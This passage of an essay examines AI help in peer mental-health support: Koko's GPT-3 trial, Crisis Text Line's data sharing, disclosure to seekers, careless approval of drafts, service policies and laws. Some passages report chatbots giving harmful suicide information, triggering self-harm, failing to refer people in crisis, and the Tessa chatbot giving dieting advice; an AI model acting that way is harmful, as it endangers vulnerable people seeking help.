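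In *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* (Trujillo, 2025), the nonprofit's chief executive writes that Loris had no access to its data after early 2020, and that Crisis Text Line never sold personally identifiable information and made no money from the relationship. Every texter receives a link to the privacy policy at the start of a conversation, must accept it to continue, and can text DELETE to have their data deleted. An IRB has also overseen the nonprofit's in-house research since 2023. danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding board member, admitted in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022) that the reports would have outraged an outsider, but explained that knowing the details had shaped boyd's own view and vote.

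A link to a policy is still weak evidence of agreement from someone who may be suicidal. Silicon Republic reports concerns that texters hadn't understood what they were accepting, and Crisis Text Line said it had heard that consent should be "clear and easy for anyone in crisis to understand". Reierson, a former volunteer, points out that the transcripts also contain the volunteers' words, so volunteers are subjects of the research too. This point applies to all peer support. Trujillo answers that volunteers had accepted a general privacy policy that covered it.

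Loris used people's words to build a product for somebody else, whereas Koko gave GPT-3 a post to help answer the person who wrote it. Most people seeking support would probably find Koko's use easier to accept. But the website's change of policy shows how a service can collect words for one purpose and later find another. A promise about AI should therefore cover what the company may keep, for how long, and whether it may train future models on the text. A collection of Koko's data had already served another purpose, supplying the supportive statements for the empathic agent in *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications*.

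### Pasting a message into a chatbot

Most supporters don't need Koko or any special tool to get AI help. Suppose the person with the stressful job sends a forum member a private message that names the employer and describes a panic attack in the office toilets. The forum member wants to answer well, so they paste the whole message into a general chatbot and ask for a kind reply. The seeker has agreed to none of the three things in the table, although here the chatbot company's handling of the text matters more than any research. The forum member probably hasn't thought of pasting the message as sharing it.

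Copying a public post into an outside AI tool is a smaller loss of privacy than copying a private message, because anyone can already read the post. But the seeker chose to tell a support community, and may not expect members to copy the post elsewhere. A supporter who copies a private message is also passing on something told in confidence. Kim and colleagues suggest that a tool built into the platform may give more control over sensitive content than outside systems do. This is an argument against simply banning AI on forums, since a ban that moderators can't enforce may push supporters towards outside tools, the least private way to get help.

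A supporter can avoid much of the problem by not giving the chatbot the seeker's words. A chatbot can usefully answer "How do I reply to someone who dreads going to work, without jumping to advice?", and the question reveals almost nothing about the seeker. The answer will be less specific, so the supporter has to connect it to the seeker's situation, which is worth doing themselves. Supporters can also practice with a simulated person, as in Lend an Ear, without using a real seeker's message. Those who want help with the exact wording can ask the seeker first.

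### If disclosure weakens the comfort

If the label effect holds for real seekers, people in distress may get less comfort from a service that discloses AI help than from one that doesn't. Disclosure may also embarrass supporters who used the tool because they struggle to write, while fluent supporters have nothing to disclose. And people don't expect a friend to mention using a spellchecker or getting a phrase from someone else.

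The strength of this case depends on how much disclosure reduces comfort, and Koko's trial supports the pessimistic view less than its reputation suggests. By Morris's later account, recipients saw the note and still preferred the AI-assisted replies. That is weak evidence, because the note was vague and there are no data to support the account, but the claim that learning about the AI ruined the support has no better evidence.

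If people would value a reply less once they knew how a supporter wrote it, that is a sign that the information matters to them, and so a reason to tell them. WIRED's question about the crisis line applies here too. If a seeker would have gone elsewhere on learning that a machine might write the answer, the service kept them by withholding that information. Caitlin Seeley of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Popular Science that people should know whether a human or a computer created what they are reading.

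AI help is also hard to keep secret. Morris thought he could recognise unedited AI drafts, and regular users might learn to do the same. Finding out that a service had concealed its use of AI could add to authorship spillover or lead people to stop asking for help. Ratings collected just after a message would miss both harms.

This doesn't require supporters to disclose every small use of software. Disclosure matters more as the AI takes over what the seeker came for, which is usually another person's attention and response. Spelling corrections and coaching that ended last week don't affect that, but a seeker has a strong claim to know if the AI drafted a reply that the supporter barely read.

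Asking seekers beforehand would ease the dilemma because it would give them a choice as well as information. A service could let them choose between the quickest reply, possibly written with AI, and one a person writes unaided. Some would take the quick reply, and others would wait, as many did in experiments. The wait may be much longer, since Koko's response times halved with AI and a volunteer may not be available at three in the morning. For someone at immediate risk, a service should provide help straight away and explain later, but that exception can't justify hiding AI from everybody else.

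The note could easily be clearer. For example, "A volunteer chose to answer you and used AI to draft this reply" would describe what both the person and the AI did, which "written in collaboration with kokobot" did not.

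## What must the human in the loop do?

A supporter who uses AI still has to read what the seeker wrote, notice signs of danger, decide what the reply should say and take responsibility for it. AI that coaches supporters leaves all of this to them, but AI that drafts replies lets them skip most of it with one click. Several crisis lines use AI to train volunteers or to decide whom to answer first, and some forbid volunteers to use it for replies. The law mostly concerns therapists and chatbots, and little of it applies to a volunteer who sends an AI draft to a stranger.

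### What a person adds

Mental Health Innovations, the British charity that runs the text line Shout, describes in *AI at scale* the support it thinks chatbots can't yet provide. Shout's volunteers listen for feelings that texters haven't named, and help them plan how to talk to a doctor, relative or friend. Trained clinicians monitor every conversation and can step in. Samaritans, whose volunteers answer calls from people in distress, warns in its *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* (2026) that chatbots may seem empathic without any understanding or accountability. Both charities provide human support and would naturally rate it highly, but their claims are specific enough to check against each form of AI help.

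Judging risk takes attention. A post about a job that gets more stressful "with each passing day" could be an ordinary complaint or the first public sign that someone isn't safe. A supporter who reads the seeker's earlier posts might learn that the seeker stopped sleeping a month ago. PeerPen drafts from the one post, so the reply would miss this unless the supporter looked.

A crisis line and a public forum may both have a human in the loop, but only the crisis line has someone who can be held accountable. Crisis Text Line's *Code of Conduct*, updated in March 2026, forbids volunteers to close conversations without assessing the texter's safety. Volunteers work with supervisors, and the organisation can dismiss volunteers who breach its privacy rules. On a public forum, a supporter can post a harmful reply under a username and never return.

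Services also differ in how much shared experience and continuing contact they offer. Crisis Text Line's volunteers are not allowed to share personal details beyond a first name or contact texters elsewhere, and they must hand over a conversation if they know the texter. Trans Lifeline, a peer hotline, describes its support as based on shared experience and identity, according to Impala's *Translifeline DBA Trans Lifeline*. AI drafts would therefore displace little shared experience at Crisis Text Line but a great deal at Trans Lifeline or on a forum for people in recovery.

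| What the person contributes | Coaching | Suggested edits | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Stays, because the supporter writes the reply | Mostly stays if the supporter writes first | Stays only if the supporter reads the post closely |
| Judgement of risk | Stays | Stays, though a smooth suggestion may distract from a warning sign | Weakens if the supporter judges the draft instead of the seeker |
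| Responsibility | Stays | Stays | Stays on paper, but means little if the supporter hasn't read the draft |
| Shared experience | Stays, unless the coach discourages talk about oneself | Stays, though a suggestion may falsely claim it | Missing unless the supporter adds it |
| Continuing relationship | Stays | Stays | Weakens if the supporter can't remember what they sent |

### When approval becomes a click

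Approving a draft is a real decision only if the supporter might have rejected it, and judging a draft takes time. At about 240 words a minute, a supporter needs 40 seconds to read a 100-word post and a 60-word draft, and more time to consider whether the draft suits the seeker. In Koko's trial, replies reportedly went out in well under a minute.

It is also hard to stay alert when almost every draft is good. Participants in the HAILEY trial flagged 2.9% of the suggestions they requested. If drafts failed at that rate, a volunteer who sent ten a week would see a bad one about every three and a half weeks. A better model would produce fewer bad drafts, giving the volunteer even less reason to expect one. Psychologists call the resulting tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked *automation bias*.

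Direct evidence on how carefully peer supporters check AI drafts is scarce. The largest record, from the Indian crisis line, is ambiguous because it groups drafts that counsellors rejected with drafts they barely changed. This group made up 70.5% of the messages they sent. Counsellors who rejected a draft had read it and disagreed, but those who left one unchanged may have thought it was good or may not have checked it. In the smaller study with a simulated client, trained peer supporters had AI suggestions throughout and still missed signs of distress.

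*When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, draws on interviews to describe volunteers at Crisis Text Line who used ChatGPT on their own initiative. One asked it how to solve problems "concerning work" or "concerning loved ones", then would "pick one or two points, summarize it, add my own idea" and send the result. This volunteer did much more than click to approve a reply. But the volunteer had no way to tell whether the advice was sound, even though the line's own platform offers expert-vetted material, and careful editing can't make up for a reviewer's lack of the knowledge needed to spot mistakes.

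Seekers sometimes notice when nobody seems to be paying attention. Mental Health Innovations reports that complaints about "robotic" conversations on its services have increased since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but it gives no figures. Some volunteers may be pasting in AI text, or texters may now suspect a machine whenever a message sounds stiff. Volunteers may also be relying on scripts, a problem older than AI. In *AI is fundamentally unable to replace human mental health workers* (2026), published by EFPSA, a European federation of psychology students, a crisis-line volunteer recalls nervously relying on example messages from training until a texter asked, "Or are you a bot?" The volunteer then began to show more personality. A supporter who relies on a script can lose the seeker's trust whether a trainer or a language model wrote it.

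Shout's response to the complaints puts a human in the loop. An AI tool flags volunteers whose conversations texters repeatedly find robotic, and a coach reads those conversations and decides whether the volunteer needs more help. The coach has a small number of cases, a clear question to answer and the authority to disagree with the flag. A volunteer approving drafts during a busy shift may have none of these.

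### What services do now

Crisis lines commonly use AI for training. Shout's trainees practise on a simulator that Mental Health Innovations and the company Slingshot AI trained on two million anonymised conversations. More than 7,100 trainees have used it since 2023, and 83% said it helped them practise. That figure measures satisfaction, though, and in the CARE trial, novices who practised without feedback became more confident while their empathy fell. Future of Good's *Kids Help Phone to develop GenAI crisis response training tool* describes a similar Canadian plan to use 750,000 anonymised transcripts of conversations with young people. Such tools keep AI out of the live conversation, but the people whose messages were used to build them may not have expected this.

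AI can also help check quality. Lines for Life, an American crisis organisation, notes that most call centres listen to only about 3% of their calls each month, and says it uses AI to improve training. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy*, updated in April 2026, says automated processes may help set the order in which texters reach a volunteer, based on urgency. Such triage can get the person in most danger a faster answer without changing what the volunteer writes, but anyone the software wrongly ranks as less urgent waits longer.

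Services are more divided about replies. The Indian crisis line gives its counsellors drafts, and the Dutch helpline tested a tool that shows counsellors what colleagues wrote in similar chats. Crisis Text Line forbids volunteers to use outside AI for anything connected with texters' conversations, including drafting replies, or even to ask it about the line's own policies. It cites confidentiality, texters' trust and the "genuine human connection" it promises. The rule apparently also bars asking a chatbot a general question that contains none of the texter's words, which would be more private. It covers third-party services, so it leaves room for a tool that Crisis Text Line might build itself.

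The rule addresses an existing practice, since one volunteer Neville interviewed copied parts of real conversations into ChatGPT to ask how to respond. Neville warns that volunteers can undermine even a clear policy by doing this, and a crisis line has no obvious way to see what a volunteer does in another browser window.

Other services go further. In its *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy*, the board of Exhale Pro-Voice, a textline for people who have had abortions, strongly recommends that counsellors, volunteers and staff use no AI for its work, including tools that only transcribe or summarise. The board worries about who could see the data and about changing rules on reproductive health information. So even a summary that no texter reads can be too risky if the subject is sensitive enough. According to Neville, Trans Lifeline says that humans always lead its support and that machine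 learning does not shape it.

The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) does not appear to have a formal position on AI yet. IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* describes a taskforce that will support "responsible, evidence-based use" and write position statements. In IASP's *Global Health Leaders Call for Suicide Prevention to be Embedded in AI* (2026), the association, Crisis Text Line and two other organisations ask for suicide prevention to be part of AI tools, their governance and online safety policy. The appeal is about chatbots and platforms, and gives no guidance to helplines deciding whether volunteers may use AI drafts. It does include a general principle from Crisis Text Line's Margaret Meagher, that human-to-human support saves lives and AI should serve it. Meagher adds that chatbots are beginning to refer people to human help, but without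 coordination or clinical standards.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes an optional feature that lets a user nominate an adult to be notified if the user may be at serious risk. The contact has a week to accept. If automated systems detect a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the notice. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT* adds that the notice contains no chat details and that OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour.

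The reviewers decide only whether there is a serious safety concern, and no notice goes out unless a person agrees that there is. The notice gives only the general reason, that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and encourages the contact to check in. The contact still has to ask what has happened and decide how to help. The feature's weakness is that users must set it up in advance. *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that this may be difficult for someone already in crisis. OpenAI says the feature is no substitute for an emergency service.

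### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly written rules for professionals who use AI with clients and for chatbots that talk to people directly. Peer supporters who use AI are in neither group.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative and some supporting tasks if they take full responsibility for its output. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapeutic communication with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment recommendation it generates. They need the client's written consent to use AI on recorded or transcribed sessions.

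As passed, the Illinois act exempts peer support, so it appears not to cover a TalkLife member who sends an AI draft. The exemption describes peer supporters as people with lived experience of mental health conditions or recovery who offer encouragement without clinical intervention. It is less clear whether the exemption applies to a volunteer without such experience or a crisis line that employs licensed counsellors.

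Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) reports that restrictions in Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee include bans on AI systems presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals and on providers using AI for therapeutic decisions. New York requires chatbot makers to have protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. None of the rules Pew describes requires a volunteer to tell a support seeker that AI helped with a message.

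Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide an AI system designed to interact with people to make sure those people know it is an AI. In AI-assisted peer support, the person interacting with the AI is the supporter, who already knows. Organisations that use AI to write text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This rule doesn't cover a private reply about a stressful job, and the duties on users of AI don't extend to personal, non-professional use.

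Both laws therefore treat human review as a safeguard. In Illinois, it lets a therapist use an AI-generated recommendation, and in the EU it can remove the duty to label a text. Neither law specifies how careful the review must be, so someone who only clicks to approve may appear as compliant as someone who reads every line. Koko's case is a reason to give seekers a clear note, but that requirement would have to come from a service's own rules.

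Britain's position on chatbots is unsettled. In December 2025, the minister responsible told a parliamentary committee that the Online Safety Act did not cover all chatbots, according to Samaritans. In Ireland, three bodies representing 14,300 mental health professionals, including the counsellors' association, called in March 2026 for a ban on AI "therapy" (IACP, 2026). Neither debate has much to do with a person who uses AI to comfort someone else.

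### No reply, a late reply or a chatbot alone

The strictest rules about AI-assisted replies seem less appealing when the alternative is no reply. Nearly a third of TalkLife threads had no reply in the data described earlier. Trans Lifeline answered 10,009 calls in 2024, 37% of those it received, up from 26% the year before. About 17,000 calls went unanswered, though some callers probably tried more than once. Samaritans answers more than 3.3 million calls a year but acknowledges that people in crisis sometimes can't get through at certain times of day.

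AI drafts would help in only some of these cases. A phone line needs more people on shift to talk with callers, and written drafts can't replace them. Drafts could help more on a forum, where some members stay silent only because they can't find the words. On a text line, their value depends on whether volunteers spend most of their time writing messages or waiting for replies.

People who get no reply can also turn to chatbots. Members of Samaritans' lived experience panel described them as private, always available and "better than nothing" out of hours. But Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 11% of people who had used chatbots for this purpose said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said that chatbot use had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Many users in the same poll said the tools were helpful.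 These are people's own accounts, and they don't show how those people would have fared without a chatbot.

Chatbots are getting better at recognising suicide risk, according to a study of more than 50,000 simulated conversations that also found significant gaps (International Business Times, *Chatbots Are Getting Better at Spotting Suicide Risk*, 2026). *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. Samaritans cites a 2025 study in which chatbots handled low and high suicide risk better than intermediate risk.

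These results suggest that a human reviewer could add most by checking whether the seeker is in danger and whether the reply points them to someone who can help. A modern AI draft will probably sound kind enough, so its tone needs less attention.

Suppose someone posts about their job at three in the morning, and the only volunteer awake is unsure what to write, so an AI drafts a reply. If the volunteer reads the post, notices a line about not wanting to wake up, and changes the draft to ask about it, the seeker is better off than with silence or a reply at noon. If the volunteer approves the draft unread, the seeker gets a chatbot's answer but believes a person has judged it. Someone talking to ChatGPT at least knows to be wary and can answer back immediately, so in this case the volunteer adds only delay and false reassurance.

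Leaving people without a reply is also partly a choice. A forum can move unanswered posts to the top of the page, and a crisis line can recruit more people. Samaritans asks the British government to cut waits for mental health care so that chatbots don't become a last resort. A service that compares AI drafts with no reply should be able to show that it has tried the other ways of getting people a reply.

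### What happens to the time saved

Support lines depend on people whose time and energy are limited. The Irish Times' *Almost 1,000 calls made to Samaritans every day last year* (2026) reports that 1,500 volunteers in Ireland answered about 345,000 calls in a year, or about 230 each. *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2021) reports that counsellors said replies take more time and effort as a chat becomes harder, sometimes to the point of writer's block. Crisis Text Line may restrict a volunteer's hours to reduce burnout. Help with wording could ease some of this strain.

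A drafting tool may not ease the part of the work that causes burnout. Much of the burden probably comes from reading about other people's despair, and supporters still have to do that to review a draft properly. A tool that made the work feel lighter by letting them skip the seeker's message would remove effort that the review depends on.

Some AI tools add to human contact. When The Trevor Project, which supports LGBTQ young people, introduced its simulator for training volunteers in 2021, it aimed to triple its number of digital volunteers that year. Nearly 70% of them volunteered on nights and weekends, so training outside office hours mattered. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How AI Can Strengthen Human Connection, Not Replace It*, Jaime-Alexis Fowler and Taymar Quezada argue that nonprofits should use AI to support the people who give care, so they can be more present with those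 seeking it. The article features Empower Work, whose peer counsellor trainers are helping to design its AI assistant.

The worry is that a service under financial pressure will use the time AI saves to cut volunteers. If AI drafts halve the time a reply takes, a helpline could answer twice as many people, give each person twice as long, or keep the same output with half the volunteers. That choice is up to the service, not determined by the software. Neville observes that companies sell AI as a "silver bullet" to helplines short of money and staff. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association closed its helpline while promoting a chatbot, Tessa, and withdrew the chatbot at about the same time because users said it gave them dieting advice. That case involved a chatbot, not AI-assisted volunteers, but the temptation to cut people is similar.

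Fewer volunteers would also mean fewer people learning to listen. In Mental Health Innovations' latest annual survey, 86% of volunteers said their training and experience had inspired them to move into a career helping others. Even if the number of volunteers stayed the same, those who only approved drafts might gain less from the work.

### Conditions a service could check

The evidence for these conditions varies in strength, but a service could test every one of them with its own records.

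- **The tool produces replies that would not otherwise come.** A forum could offer it to a random half of members and compare how many unanswered posts each half picks up. In the vaccine experiment, AI help did not make people more willing to post, so a service shouldn't assume that it will.
- **Supporters put something of their own in before they see a draft.** The interface could ask for one sentence first, even "Don't worry! I'm there for you." PeerPen's users suggest that this helps a supporter notice when a draft departs from what they meant, though that evidence comes from 15 interviews.
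- **Supporters catch bad drafts.** A service could plant unsuitable ones in practice sessions, never in real conversations, and count how many get through. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by adding images of fake weapons.
- **The records separate rejected, edited and unchanged drafts.** The Indian figure shows how little a combined category reveals. A supporter who sends nearly everything unchanged within seconds may need a shorter shift or a conversation with a coach.
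- **Someone trained handles signs of suicide risk.** HAILEY kept such posts away from its model, and Shout has clinicians who can intervene. The service could read a sample of high-risk conversations each month to see whether they reached that person in time.
- **Seekers know and can refuse.** In an Australian survey that Neville cites, about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automated technology. The survey did not ask about drafts that a person checks, so a service should ask its own users, including whether they understood the notice.
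- **Supporters can still manage without the tool.** Over half of the Indian counsellors interviewed raised concerns about losing skills. Regular shifts without AI would show whether they are right, provided the service compares the replies.
- **Saved time goes back to seekers.** A service could publish its number of volunteers, its answer rate and the average length of its conversations before and after it adopts the tool. Trans Lifeline already publishes its answer rate, even though the figure is not flattering.
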